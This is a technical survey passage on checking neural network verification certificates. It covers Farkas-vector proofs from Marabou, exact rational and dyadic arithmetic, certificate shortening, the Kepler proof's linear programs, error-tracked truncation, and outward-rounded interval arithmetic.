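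Marabou also derives bounds from the ReLU itself. If the equations force a neuron's input to be at most 0, for example, its output must be 0. No weighted sum of linear constraints proves this, so the certificate records it as what Desmartin and colleagues call a "theory lemma". Each lemma consists of a Farkas vector that proves the input bound and the name of the rule that derives the output bound from it. The checker accepts only a fixed list of rules, and each rule adds code that must be correct.

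### What the floating-point checker left open

The general-purpose logic solver cvc5 took less than 20 seconds to settle each of the 77 leaves rejected in the 2022 evaluation. Most of the affected queries had only a few rejected leaves, but one had many, and Isac and colleagues suspect that its equations contain very small coefficients. They suggest having a solver like cvc5 write a new proof for each rejected leaf and inserting it into the tree. This is practical because single leaves are much easier to solve than the original query.

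They attribute the failures to faulty vectors from Marabou. That is plausible, but their checker also rounds, so it could have rejected a correct vector whose total was only just below zero. Rechecking the 77 vectors in fractions would show which explanation is right. Rounding also makes the accepted leaves uncertain, because a floating-point checker can mistake a total of zero for a slightly negative one. Neither doubt makes the UNSAT answers likely to be wrong, but a certificate is supposed to remove such doubts.

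### The Imandra checker

Desmartin and colleagues rebuilt the checker in Imandra, an interactive theorem prover whose programming language is a subset of OCaml. Imandra's real numbers have unlimited precision, so the checker's arithmetic has no rounding errors. Because the checker and the proof about it are written in the same language, nobody has to show that the running code matches a separate mathematical model.

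Their main theorem is that if the checker accepts a tree, no assignment of values satisfies the equations, bounds and ReLU constraints at its root. The proof is by induction. A leaf has no solution, because one would make the weighted sum both negative and nonnegative. At a split, any solution for the parent also solves one of the two children, so if neither child has a solution, the parent has none.

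The leaf argument is the easy half of the Farkas lemma. A checker's soundness doesn't depend on the harder half, that a suitable vector exists for every infeasible system. If that half were false, some true properties would have no certificate, but the checker would still accept no false ones. Proving even the easy half took nearly 200 lines, including supporting lemmas.

The theorem leaves two gaps. Desmartin and colleagues implemented the theory lemmas but did not prove them sound, and they switched off the corresponding deductions in Marabou for their tests. They describe these lemmas as key to scaling up to larger problems, so the fully proved checker handles only the simpler proofs. The theorem also starts from the query (the table of equations and the bounds) rather than the network file, so someone still has to confirm that the query describes the right network. The 2022 version of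 Marabou makes this harder because it simplifies the query before it starts recording a proof.

The tests used two sets of problems, one about a network that predicts collisions between two vehicles on curved paths and the other about a robot controller. The times are averages in seconds.

| | Vehicle collisions | Robot navigation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU neurons | 137 | 32 |
| Proofs checked | 276 | 180 |
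| Marabou, finding the answer | 5.40 | 5.62 |
| C++ checker | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| Imandra checker | 24.64 | 26.72 |

Both checkers accepted all 456 proofs, so exact arithmetic revealed no false acceptances by the C++ program on these problems. The comparison excludes 50 proofs of 5 MB or more, where speed would matter most.

The Imandra checker took roughly 8,000 times as long as the C++ checker on the first set and 900 times as long on the second. These ratios reflect many differences between the two programs besides exact arithmetic. For example, the Imandra checker stores its data in linked lists, which suit proofs by induction, where an ordinary C++ program would use arrays. Changing the 300th bound in a linked list requires traversing and copying the 299 before it, while changing it in an array takes a single step.

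The lists also contain many zeros, because the published algorithm turns each bound into a polynomial with a coefficient for every variable, although only one variable appears in it. The vehicle network has 137 ReLU neurons with three variables each, so it has at least 411 variables and 822 bounds, unless Marabou simplified some away. Writing out those bounds takes more than 330,000 numbers, and all but about 1,600 of them are zero. The check doesn't require writing out the zeros. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* gives the amount of computation in an exact Farkas check as linear in the number of nonzero entries and in the length of the fractions, although the fractions can grow during the calculation.

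Desmartin and colleagues attribute the slowdown to both the arithmetic and the data structures, and leave a detailed analysis to future work. They expect that better data structures, such as maps, could make the checker significantly faster. Measuring how much exact arithmetic alone slows the checker would require comparing two versions that differ only in number type. Without that comparison, the timings are good evidence that this program is slow but only weak evidence about exact arithmetic in general.

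### Smaller proofs for the same checker

Removing unnecessary steps from a proof also saves checking time. In their 2025 paper on proof minimisation, Isac and colleagues removed lemmas that Marabou had recorded but the proof didn't need. Their method starts from the Farkas vector at each leaf, finds the bounds the vector uses, and traces them back to the lemmas that produced them. It then repeats this for those lemmas, and discards the lemmas it doesn't reach.

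It then looks for lemmas that the proof uses but doesn't need, because the total at each leaf stays negative without them. Suppose a leaf's total is −2, and one lemma lowered an upper bound from 1 to 0 for a variable with coefficient 1. Without the lemma the total is −1, which is still a contradiction, so the method can remove the lemma.

Across six sets of problems, the best version of the method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average and cut checking time by about 30% to 88%, but solving took 7% to 20% longer. On the airborne collision avoidance networks, the average proof shrank from about 302,000 vectors to 53,000, and checking time fell from 66 seconds to 8. The original method ran out of memory on 57 of 180 queries. The simplest version of the new method never ran out of memory, but it ran out of time on 29 queries.

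These times come from Marabou's own floating-point checker. Isac and colleagues intend to extend the Imandra checker to lemmas and then measure the savings there. Minimisation suits an exact checker well, because a total of −10^-12 is as good a contradiction as −2. In a floating-point checker, the slack that minimisation uses up would otherwise protect against rounding errors. As printed, the algorithm removes a lemma even when this uses up the slack completely. The leaf would then have a total of exactly 0, which is not a contradiction, so an exact checker would reject it.

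Minimisation can't remove leaves, because every branch needs its own contradiction. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the size of a Marabou proof depends heavily on the number of splits. The largest network in the minimisation experiments had seven layers of 250 neurons, and its minimised proofs still took about six minutes on average to check.

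Marabou's certificates also cover only some verification methods. Marabou isn't among the 13 tools that Ladner and colleagues list for VNN-COMP 2026, and its proofs have not yet been extended to the linear relaxations that α,β-CROWN and its relatives depend on. For relaxation certificates, the Lean checker by George and colleagues comes closest to being practical. On 30 problems with a handwritten-digit network, it proved 6 properties with its own bounds. An external optimiser found bounds good enough for 13, but those properties count as proved only after the Lean checker has replayed the bounds, which it did here in floating point.

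### A certificate format built on fractions

Gokavarapu's December 2025 paper starts from the checker rather than an existing verifier. It describes a calculus in which every number is a fraction. The calculus consists of a small set of certificate types and rules for checking and combining them. Whenever a verifier tightens a bound, fixes a neuron's state, learns a new inequality or discards part of the input region, it must write out multipliers that justify the step.

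In one worked example, this avoids a case split. A neuron has the input s = −2x − 1/5, with x between 0 and 1, and the available constraints are −x ≤ 0 and 2x + s ≤ −1/5. Multiplying the first by 2 and adding the second gives s ≤ −1/5. The neuron is therefore always off, so the verifier can replace its output with 0 without considering the case where the neuron is on.

In another example, the verifier discards a small region of the input space. Two neurons each output at most 1/8 there, but a counterexample would need their outputs to sum to at least 1/3. Adding the three constraints gives the contradiction 0 ≤ −1/12, so the region contains no counterexample. The bounds of 1/8 come from a line that Gokavarapu had already justified for the whole input space, so the certificate doesn't have to prove the line again for this region.

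Besides soundness, Gokavarapu proves two results about these certificates. First, if a linear inequality follows from a solvable set of linear constraints with rational coefficients, some list of rational multipliers proves it, so restricting certificates to fractions loses nothing for the linear part of the problem. Second, if a set of constraints in d variables has no solution, some Farkas vector with at most d + 1 nonzero multipliers proves this, no matter how many constraints there are. The first leaf of the small network uses exactly d + 1 multipliers, since it combines four constraints in three variables (y, h1 and h2) to get 0 ≤ −0.1. In a large network d is also large, so a single leaf may still need thousands of multipliers.

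Converting a floating-point solver's output to exact fractions is the difficult step in practice. Gokavarapu's checker requires the coefficients to cancel exactly, and rounding each multiplier separately usually prevents this. The paper notes that a solver's output can be made rational but gives no detailed procedure. One option is to use the solver only to identify which constraints matter, then solve the resulting equations exactly. Another is to cancel each leftover coefficient with a small multiple of that variable's bound, as Marabou does. This second option weakens the result slightly but needs no exact solver.

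The paper contains no experiments. Its largest example has two inputs and two ReLU neurons, and its proofs are done by hand, not in a theorem prover. The paper shows that the format is sound and that fractions suffice for linear reasoning. It provides no evidence about how large certificates for real networks would be, how long they would take to check, or how much work it would take to make an existing verifier produce them.

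### Functions with no exact rational value

Exact rational checking depends on ReLU mapping rational numbers to rational numbers. Other piecewise-linear functions, such as the maximum of two values, do the same. The exponential function e^x and the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−x)) do not, since both are irrational for every rational x except 0. The square root of a rational number is rational only in special cases, such as √(9/4) = 3/2. This can affect ReLU networks too, because batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales its inputs, divides by the square root of a stored number.

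The end-point test used for ReLU also fails for the sigmoid. The sigmoid bends upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones, so a line can be on or above the curve at both ends and still fall below it in between. Over the range from −4 to 4, the line through the two end points is at 0.74 when x = 2, while the sigmoid is at 0.88. A checker that applied the ReLU test would wrongly accept this line as an upper bound. It needs a separate argument about the shape of each such function.

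An exact checker can still handle these functions if it encloses each value it cannot represent between two fractions. To confirm that √2 lies between 1.4142 and 1.4143, for example, it squares both numbers and checks that 2 lies between the results. The exponential function has no such simple test, so the checker has to sum terms of a series and use a proved bound on the remainder, or get the enclosure from elsewhere. George and colleagues can obtain theirs from Arb/FLINT, a library that computes guaranteed enclosures, and they list it as something that Lean does not verify. Once a checker uses enclosures, it is calculating with intervals, even if their endpoints are fractions.

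## How long the exact numbers become and how to shorten them

An exact checker keeps every digit its calculations produce. In the small network with y = h1 − h2, the fractions never grew beyond a digit or two. In a network with eight hidden layers, they can stay at a few hundred bits or become too large for any computer's memory, depending on how the slopes and ranges are written in the certificate.

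### Dyadic slopes

Suppose each hidden layer has 256 ReLU neurons, each weight is a 32-bit integer divided by a fixed power of two, and the certificate gives each slope as an 8-bit integer divided by 256. The checker works backwards from the output y. At each layer, it replaces every neuron's output with a line and every neuron's input with the formula that defines it, which turns the coefficients for that layer into coefficients for the layer before.

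Multiplying a coefficient by a slope adds at most 8 bits, and multiplying it by a weight adds at most 32. Each new coefficient is a sum of 256 such products, so it is at most 256 times the largest of them, which adds up to 8 more bits. Coefficients therefore grow by at most 48 bits per layer. A coefficient that starts as 1 at the output has at most 384 bits after eight layers, which fits in six 64-bit machine words. The intercepts and biases make the constant term slightly longer.

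A float32 weight has only 24 significant bits, but the weights in a layer need a common denominator. For weights between 1/512 and 1 in absolute value, 32 bits are enough. Smaller weights need more, and a network file may contain very small ones by accident or because an attacker put them there. Every finite float32 number is a multiple of 2^-149 and smaller than 2^128 in absolute value, so 277 bits are always enough. Even with a hostile file, the numbers grow by at most 293 bits per layer, or 2,344 bits after eight layers.

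### Exact slopes

The best line above a ReLU whose input ranges from l to u has slope u/(u − l). If l and u are integers divided by the same power of two, the power cancels, and the slope's denominator can be any integer. The range from −2 to 1 gives 1/3, and the range from −3 to 2 gives 2/5. A sum that contains both slopes needs the denominator 15, and a third neuron with denominator 7 raises this to 105.

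Suppose all 256 neurons in a layer are unstable, meaning that their ranges contain both positive and negative numbers, and each u − l takes 32 bits. The common denominator can then take 256 × 32 = 8,192 bits. Each further layer adds 256 more denominators, so after eight layers the length can reach 65,536 bits, or 8 kilobytes for each coefficient. Cancelling common factors reduces this somewhat, but unrelated integers rarely share large factors.

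Multiplying out the denominators doesn't shorten the numbers. The inequality 3·h1 ≤ z1 + 2 contains only integers, but to combine it with one that starts with 5·h, the checker has to scale them so that their leading coefficients are both 15. The same 8,192 bits then appear in the integers instead of the denominator.

The numbers grow much faster if the checker also recomputes the ranges exactly. Verifiers of the CROWN family usually compute each neuron's range from the relaxation of the earlier layers, because tight ranges give tight lines. In exact fractions, the 8,192-bit denominator from the first layer carries over into the ranges of the second. Each slope in the second layer then has a denominator of about that length, and the common denominator is the product of 256 of them. The length therefore grows by a factor of about 257 at every layer.

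The table gives these worst cases in bits. The last two columns count only the denominators that come from slopes.

| Hidden layers | 8-bit dyadic slopes | Exact slopes, short ranges | Exact slopes, exact ranges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 48 | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| 2 | 96 | 16,384 | 2.1 million |
| 3 | 144 | 24,576 | 540 million |
| 8 | 384 | 65,536 | 6 × 10^20 |

A certificate can prevent the growth in the last column by stating slightly wider ranges with short end points. The checker computes the range that the earlier lines imply, confirms that the stated range contains it, then discards the computed range and its long numbers and uses the stated one. Plain interval ranges, which George and colleagues' checker recomputes, never have this problem because they involve no slopes, but they are looser.

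### Repeated squaring

Some checks repeatedly multiply a matrix by itself. The exact certifier that Murray attacked, described in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025), does this. For each layer except the last, it needs a bound on the operator norm of the weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The product of these norms and a similar factor for the output layer gives the constant L, which limits how fast the gap between two scores can change.

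To bound the norm, the certifier multiplies the matrix by its transpose (the matrix with its rows and columns swapped), then does the same to the result, and so on. The numbers double in length each time, just as squaring 3/2 repeatedly gives 9/4, 81/16 and 6561/256. After 12 rounds, a 24-bit number grows to 24 × 2^12 = 98,304 bits, not counting the bits that the additions contribute. A matrix of such numbers with 128 rows and columns would take about 200 megabytes, and one for the first layer of a CIFAR-10 network, which has 3,072 inputs, would take about 116 gigabytes.

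### What it costs to reduce a fraction

Besides growing long, general fractions take extra computation to reduce. The rule a/b + c/d = (ad + cb)/(bd) multiplies the denominators even when they are equal. Adding 256 fractions with denominator 3 this way gives the denominator 3^256, which has 406 bits, although 3 would do. Libraries therefore usually reduce the result after every operation, which requires finding the greatest common divisor of the numerator and denominator.

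The standard method for reducing a fraction is to find the greatest common divisor with Euclid's algorithm, which divides the larger number by the smaller, then the smaller by the remainder, and so on until the remainder is 0. For 334/1000, dividing 1000 by 334 leaves 332, dividing 334 by 332 leaves 2, and dividing 332 by 2 leaves 0. The last nonzero remainder, 2, is the greatest common divisor, so the fraction reduces to 167/500. Two 384-bit integers need about 220 such divisions on average. Good libraries combine many of these steps, but a reduction still usually takes longer than the multiplication before it.

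Dyadic numbers don't need to be reduced with a greatest common divisor. To add a/2^j and c/2^k, the program shifts one numerator to the left until the exponents agree, then adds. The new denominator is the larger of the two instead of their product, and the program stores only its exponent. If the numerator ends in binary zeros, the program can drop them with another shift, but it doesn't have to. A dyadic checker needs integer addition, multiplication, comparison and shifting, but no division or greatest common divisor, so an auditor has less code to read.

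A checker that must accept general fractions can reduce them less often. Gokavarapu defines a normal form that multiplies a whole vector by a common denominator, then divides the resulting integers by their greatest common divisor. A Farkas vector stays valid after this scaling, because a contradiction multiplied by a positive number is still a contradiction. For an entailment certificate, the target inequality must be multiplied by the same factor. The verifier's side can do all of this before the check, so that the checker receives integer multipliers.

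### Shortening the certificate before the check

The most useful remedy for long slopes is a program that runs between the verifier and the checker and replaces long numbers with short ones. This works because the certificate can use any valid line. Nobody has to trust the program, because the checker tests its output like any other certificate.

In the small network, the best lines have slope 1/3, and the line above h1 has intercept 2/3. Replace them with a slope of 0.34 and an intercept of 0.68 for h1, and with a = 0.34 for h2. The checker tests the upper line at both ends of the range:

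- at z1 = −2 the line gives −0.68 + 0.68 = 0, and ReLU gives 0
- at z1 = 1 the line gives 0.34 + 0.68 = 1.02, and ReLU gives 1

The lower line is valid because 0.34 lies between 0 and 1. In terms of x, the upper line is 0.51x + 0.51 and the lower line is 0.51x + 0.17, so the bound is y ≤ 0.34. This is 1/150 above the best bound, 1/3, and the certificate contains only two-digit numbers.

The program can round the slope up or down, as long as it then chooses the intercept to match. For a slope s, the line passes the test at the lower end if the intercept is at least −s·l, and at the upper end if it is at least u − s·u. The program takes the larger of these two values and rounds it up. For a slope of 0.33, the values are 0.66 and 0.67, so the intercept is 0.67. With a = 0.33 for h2, the bound is again 0.34.

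With 8-bit dyadic numbers, the slope becomes 85/256 and the intercept 171/256. Using 85/256 for h2 as well gives a bound of 86/256, or about 0.336. In general, changing the slope by δ and adjusting the intercept raises the line by at most |δ|·(u − l) anywhere in the range. The nearest 8-bit slope is off by at most 1/512, so for a range of width 3 the loss is less than 0.006. Later layers multiply this loss by their own weights and slopes, which can magnify it.

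Work on exact optimisation provides some evidence that shorter numbers are worth a small loss. In *Safe and Verified Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts in a Rational MIP Framework*, Eifler and Gleixner (2023) worked on a solver that finds exact solutions to linear problems in which some variables must be integers. The solver speeds up its search by adding cuts, extra inequalities that every permitted solution satisfies. These cuts had long coefficients, and the solver's exact linear programming component sometimes became extremely slow or stopped without a result.

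Their remedy limits the denominators and uses the variables' bounds to work out how much to increase the constant so that the inequality stays valid. Suppose the solver has derived y ≤ 0.3337x + 0.2, where x lies between −1 and 1. Replacing 0.3337 with 0.33 removes 0.0037x, which is never more than 0.0037, so adding 0.0037 to the constant gives the valid inequality y ≤ 0.33x + 0.2037. The constant can then be rounded up to give y ≤ 0.33x + 0.21, which is also valid.

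They limited denominators to 2^17 and tested 132 problems with three random seeds each, or 396 runs.

| | No cuts | Cuts with long coefficients | Cuts with short coefficients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs solved within two hours | 130 | 152 | 158 |
| Average total time (seconds) | 1,121 | 914 | 821 |
| Average time in exact linear programs (seconds) | 7.1 | 18.7 | 11.1 |

The search needed about 1% more steps with the shorter coefficients, so the weakening did little harm. These times are for a solver, which has to find solutions as well as check them, so they may not apply to a checker.

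Eifler and Gleixner use continued fractions to find the closest fraction whose denominator is within the limit. For any limit from 3 to 2^17, their method also turns 6,004,799,503,160,661/2^54, the double-precision number nearest to 1/3, back into 1/3. A program could use this to repair a certificate for y ≤ 1/3 that an exact checker rejects only because the verifier rounded the slope.

But continued fractions give each neuron its own denominator. For 256 slopes with unrelated 17-bit denominators, the common denominator can take 4,352 bits. If the denominators are powers of two up to 2^17, the common denominator is also a power of two, with an exponent of at most 17. Dyadic slopes therefore suit most neurons, and other fractions are worth using only where a tight property needs the exact value.

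The number of steps in a certificate can matter more than the length of its numbers. Eifler, Gleixner and Pulaj (2018), in *Chvátal's Conjecture Holds for Ground Sets of Seven Elements*, used a similar exact solver to prove a case of a conjecture about families of sets. A better formulation of the problem reduced the certificate from 21,000 to 163 megabytes and the checking time from 1,258 to 29 seconds.

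### When shortening fails

Shortening the numbers reduces the margin between the proved bound and the property's threshold. The certificate with slope 0.34 proves y ≤ 0.34 but not y ≤ 1/3. In this example, each extra bit in the slope roughly halves the loss on average. A threshold of 1/3 + 10^-6 needs only 19 bits, but no dyadic slope is enough for a threshold of exactly 1/3. Eifler and Gleixner suspect a similar effect in their solver, where the tolerance is exactly zero and even slightly weaker cuts may prevent the solver from discarding a branch or recognising an optimal solution.

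A certificate may lack margin even when the property holds with plenty. The true maximum of y is 0, and a verifier can prove y ≤ 0 by splitting the input range at x = 0. For inputs below 0, the first neuron is off and y = −h2. For inputs above 0, the second neuron is on, and the relaxation gives y ≤ −0.5. With this split, the threshold 1/3 leaves plenty of margin for using short slopes. For the property y ≤ 0, splitting cannot create a margin, so every number that affects the bound has to be exact or happen to round without pushing the bound above 0.

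Isac and colleagues' proof minimisation uses up the same margin, so whoever combines the two methods has to decide which one gets the slack.

Shortening the numbers can also break the exact cancellation that Gokavarapu's checker requires. If the line for h1 has slope 0.34 but the multiplier for the equation that defines z1 is 0.33, then 0.01·z1 is left over and the checker rejects the certificate. The program that shortens the numbers therefore has to recompute the dependent multipliers instead of rounding each one separately.

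The layered structure of a network makes this easy. The program first fixes the short slopes and then works backwards from the output. The equation that defines each neuron's input has coefficient 1 for that input, so the multiplier that cancels it is the coefficient accumulated so far. The program therefore needs no division or exact solver. The multipliers grow by the 48 bits per layer calculated above, and the bounds on the network's inputs cancel whatever remains at the end.

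For certificates without this structure, Eifler and Gleixner add a completion step. Their toy example has three constraints, 3·x1 − 4·x2 ≤ 2, −x1 + 6·x2 ≤ 3 and x2 ≤ 4. Adding one third of the first to the second gives (14/3)·x2 ≤ 11/3. If the solver's rounding turns this into 5·x2 ≤ 5, a strict checker rejects the step because 14/3 isn't 5. The completion program computes the difference between the two coefficients, 1/3, and adds one third of x2 ≤ 4, which gives exactly 5·x2 ≤ 5.

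A separate script completes the certificate after the solver finishes, so the checker stays as simple as before. On 49 problems, completion took 26 seconds on average and checking took 40, compared with 914 seconds for solving with certificates switched on. The script can also complete a step by solving a linear program exactly, but this takes a lot of computation and may fail.

### The linear programs in the Kepler proof

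*A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015) uses the same technique on a large scale. The conjecture says that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the one grocers use to stack oranges. The paper reduces part of the problem to 43,078 systems of linear inequalities, and the proof assistant HOL Light has to confirm that none of them has a solution, using a Farkas vector for each system from an ordinary floating-point solver.

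The original inequalities can contain irrational numbers, so a program first replaces these with short decimals. In one example the system is

- x − √2·y ≤ π
- x + y ≤ √35
- x ≥ 5 and y ≥ 0

Since y isn't negative, replacing √2 with 1.42 and π with 3.15 only weakens the first inequality. Similarly, 6 can replace √35. The shorter system still has no solution, so the original has none either.

Next, a program turns the solver's imprecise vector into one that cancels exactly. With upper bounds of 10 on both variables, it gives the following multipliers:

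| Constraint | Multiplier | Contribution to the right-hand side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x − 1.42y ≤ 3.15 | 0.704 | 2.2176 |
| x + y ≤ 6 | 1 | 6 |
| −x ≤ −5 | 1.705 | −8.525 |
| x ≤ 10 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| −y ≤ 0 | 0.00032 | 0 |

The coefficients of x and y add up to exactly zero, and the right-hand sides add up to −0.2974, so the system has no solution. The small multipliers in the last two rows cancel the remainders left by rounding. A better vector would use 1.704 for −x ≤ −5 and drop x ≤ 10, giving −0.3024, but any negative total proves that the system has no solution.

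Finally, the program multiplies everything by a power of 10, so HOL Light only adds and multiplies integers. Checking all 43,078 systems took about 15 hours on one 2.4 GHz computer, or about 1.3 seconds each, excluding the time to prepare the vectors. This was fast for a proof assistant that derives each arithmetic result from logical rules. *Efficient Formal Verification of Bounds of Linear Programs* (Solovyev and Hales, 2011) had addressed this kind of check.

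An earlier attempt used the proof assistant Isabelle. In *Proving Bounds for Real Linear Programs in Isabelle/HOL*, Obua expected to bound about 100,000 linear programs in about 10 days on a 3 GHz Pentium 4. The largest had about 2,000 inequalities in 200 variables. The method needs a range for every variable in advance, because the ranges limit how much a leftover coefficient can contribute. *A proof of the dodecahedral conjecture*, which concerns a related packing problem, corrects its certificates in the same way but uses interval arithmetic for the matrix products.

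Neural network certificates meet Obua's condition whenever the input region is bounded, since every neuron then has a finite range. If a relaxation is too weak, the problem can be split into cases, as was done in the Kepler proof for about half of the sphere arrangements. A program kept splitting those problems until each case had a contradiction that could still hold after rounding. The main difference is that a network can have thousands of neurons, so its sums are longer and its leftover terms may use up more of the margin.

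### Truncating inside the check

Shortening the certificate doesn't keep the numbers short during repeated squaring, because their length comes from the network's weights. Tobler and colleagues instead shorten the numbers during the calculation and keep a bound on the resulting error.

The certifier bounds the operator norm using the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the operator norm, but for a matrix with 128 rows and columns it can be up to √128, or about 11, times too large. Multiplying a matrix by its transpose squares the operator norm. The certifier repeats this step 12 times, computes the Frobenius norm of the result, and takes the square root 12 times, which also shrinks the excess factor. Without truncation, a factor of 11 would become about 1.0006.

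The certifier keeps the numbers short by adding two steps to each round. It divides the product by r, an upper bound on the product's Frobenius norm, so that no entry exceeds 1 in absolute value, and then truncates every entry to 16 decimal places. Each entry is then an integer of at most 54 bits over 10^16. Entries of the next product have about 115 bits before they are truncated, compared with 98,304 bits after 12 rounds without truncation.

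The certifier then has to account for the part it cut off, a matrix E whose entries are all below 10^-16. Weyl's inequality says that adding E to a symmetric matrix changes its largest eigenvalue by at most the operator norm of E. For the matrices here, the largest eigenvalue is the operator norm, so

norm before cutting ≤ norm after cutting + norm of E

The certifier records r and an upper bound e on the norm of E in every round. After the last round, it works backwards, turning a bound v for one round into the bound √(r·(v + e)) for the round before. For a 128 × 128 matrix, the norm of E is at most about 10^-14, but e can be about 7 × 10^-12 because the certifier's square root method is imprecise for very small numbers. Each square root halves the relative error, so errors from later rounds shrink as the certifier works backwards.

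Square roots are usually irrational, so the certifier needs upper bounds for them too. It uses Heron's method, which replaces a guess r for √x with the average of r and x/r. This average is never below √x, so the certifier can stop after any step and still have a valid bound. It stops when a step changes the guess by at most 10^-11.

Tobler and colleagues tested their certifier on a network whose weights are about 10^-38. The network's true rate of change is about 2 × 10^-38, but the certifier's bound was 7 × 10^-12. This bound is safe but far too high, because Heron's method for square roots starts at 1 for small inputs and had halved the guess only 37 times when it stopped. An earlier floating-point certifier by Leino and colleagues computed 0 for the same network and certified every output as robust at any distance.

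Leino and colleagues' program also shows why the error has to be tracked. To avoid division by zero, it adds 10^-9 to a number before dividing by it, and it never corrects for this. When the weights are small, this makes the computed norms too low. Tobler and colleagues rescaled the weights of an ordinary MNIST network to exploit this. The program then reported that 98.42% of the test images were correctly classified and robust at distance 1.58, but Tobler and colleagues found counterexamples for 8,682 of the images it had certified.

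Tracking the error reduces accuracy very little. The table compares the percentage of test images that the exact certifier accepts with the percentage that Leino and colleagues' program accepts on the same networks, which had no rescaled weights.

| Network | Exact certifier | Floating-point program | Time to compute the bounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.76 | 17 minutes |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65 | 83.70 | 20 minutes |
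| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 46.42 | 19 hours |

The certifier computes these bounds once per network, and each output then takes about 8 milliseconds. Truncation keeps the numbers at a steady length, so the running time grows only in proportion to the number of rounds.

The CIFAR-10 computation seems to have taken 19 hours mainly because the first matrix is large. The work in a round grows roughly with the cube of the number of inputs, so CIFAR-10, with 3,072 inputs to MNIST's 784, needs about 60 times as many multiplications per round. It took 67 times as long as MNIST, with one more round. Cutting the numbers to fewer digits would therefore help only a little, while a small exact check of a floating-point result can avoid most of the multiplications.

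Truncating numbers inside the check gives an auditor more code to examine, because the code that truncates them and tracks the error belongs to the trusted computing base. A program that shortens the certificate beforehand is outside that base, since its bugs cannot cause a false acceptance. Tobler and colleagues dealt with the added trusted code by proving it correct in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.

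A checker for relaxation certificates could truncate in a similar way. After each layer, it would cut the coefficients to, for example, 64 bits and add to the constant term the largest amount that the discarded parts could contribute over the neurons' ranges. With short dyadic slopes, however, eight layers need only 384 bits, so the extra code would save little. Truncation becomes worthwhile for much deeper networks, or where the check multiplies long numbers.

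A truncated number with an error bound is close to an interval. Tobler and colleagues suggest that their certifier might run faster if it were compiled to sound interval arithmetic instead of fractions of unlimited length.

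## Checking a certificate in outward-rounded interval arithmetic

Outward-rounded interval arithmetic tracks an error bound for every number in a calculation, much as Tobler and colleagues do for their truncated numbers. Both ends of each interval are ordinary floating-point numbers, so they don't take up more memory as the calculation proceeds, as exact fractions can, but the checker computes only a range that contains the exact result.

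### The operations and the containment theorem

Let ↓(t) be the largest representable number that is at most t, and ↑(t) the smallest that is at least t. For two intervals [a, b] and [c, d], the operations are:

| Operation | Lower end | Upper end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | ↓(a + c) | ↑(b + d) |
| Subtraction | ↓(a − d) | ↑(b − c) |
| Multiplication | smallest of ↓(ac), ↓(ad), ↓(bc), ↓(bd) | largest of ↑(ac), ↑(ad), ↑(bc), ↑(bd) |
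| Division, if [c, d] does not contain 0 | smallest of ↓(a/c), ↓(a/d), ↓(b/c), ↓(b/d) | largest of ↑(a/c), ↑(a/d), ↑(b/c), ↑(b/d) |
| ReLU of [a, b] | max(0, a) | max(0, b) |

With three decimal digits, 1.5 times [0.333, 0.334] is [0.499, 0.501], because the exact lower product, 0.4995, rounds down to 0.499.

Multiplication rarely needs all four products. Bohlender and Kulisch, in *Interval Arithmetic Standard*, distinguish nine cases by the signs of the end points, and eight of them need only one product for each end of the result. If no end point is negative, for example, the result is [↓(ac), ↑(bd)]. All four products are needed only when each interval contains both negative and positive numbers.

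By the containment theorem, if every input lies in its interval, the exact value of the whole expression lies in the computed interval. Hickey, Ju and van Emden, in *Interval Arithmetic*, credit the first proof to Moore and note that later writers called the theorem the "Fundamental Theorem of Interval Arithmetic".

The proof starts with a single operation. Suppose x lies in [a, b] and y lies in [c, d]. For addition,

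↓(a + c) ≤ a + c ≤ x + y ≤ b + d ≤ ↑(b + d)

Subtraction works the same way with c and d swapped. For multiplication with y fixed, x·y changes steadily from a·y to b·y as x moves from a to b, so it always lies between them. By the same argument, a·y lies between a·c and a·d, and b·y lies between b·c and b·d. Therefore x·y lies between the smallest and largest of these four corner products, and outward rounding can only widen this range. The argument also covers division when the interval for y excludes 0, because x/y is then monotonic in y. ReLU never falls as its input rises, so its values at the end points of the input interval give its range.

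The theorem follows by induction for longer expressions, because each operation's exact result lies in its computed interval, and that interval is an input to the next operation.

The proof uses only one fact about the hardware, that ↓ never gives a result above the exact value and ↑ never gives one below it. *Interval Semantics for Standard Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2008) derives this fact for the four basic operations from IEEE 754, the standard that defines floating-point arithmetic. A program must still take care to make the processor round in the right direction. Proof assistants can check the rest of the argument. In *Verified Real Number Calculations* (2007), Daumas, Lester and Muñoz used the proof assistant PVS to prove containment for each operation on intervals with rational endpoints.

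The theorem does not limit how wide the intervals become. *Testing interval arithmetic libraries, including their IEEE-1788 compliance* (2022) points out that a sine function that returned [−1, 1] for every argument would satisfy it. The theorem makes a checker sound, but the checker is useful only if the intervals stay narrow.

### Dot products and the final comparison

A checker spends most of its time on dot products, w1·z1 + … + wn·zn + b. It knows the weights and the bias exactly, and it knows that each zi lies in an interval [li, ui]. The sign of each weight determines which end point gives the larger product, so the checker needs only two passes:

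1. Round up throughout. Start with b, and for each i add wi·ui if wi is positive or wi·li if it is negative. The total is the upper end.
2. Round down throughout. Start with b again, and for each i add wi·li if wi is positive or wi·ui if it is negative. The total is the lower end.

This takes about twice as much work as an ordinary dot product and changes the rounding direction only once. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, apply the idea to whole layers by splitting each weight matrix into its positive and negative parts.

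When the checker works backwards through a relaxation certificate, the coefficients become intervals too. The weights stay exact, so the checker can use the same two passes with coefficient intervals in place of the neurons' ranges. It uses the line above the ReLU for a positive coefficient and the line below for a negative one, but rounding can produce a coefficient interval that contains 0. Since a ReLU's output h is never negative, c·h is at most ĉ·h, where ĉ is the upper end of the interval for c. The checker can therefore use ĉ, whose sign it knows, in place of c.

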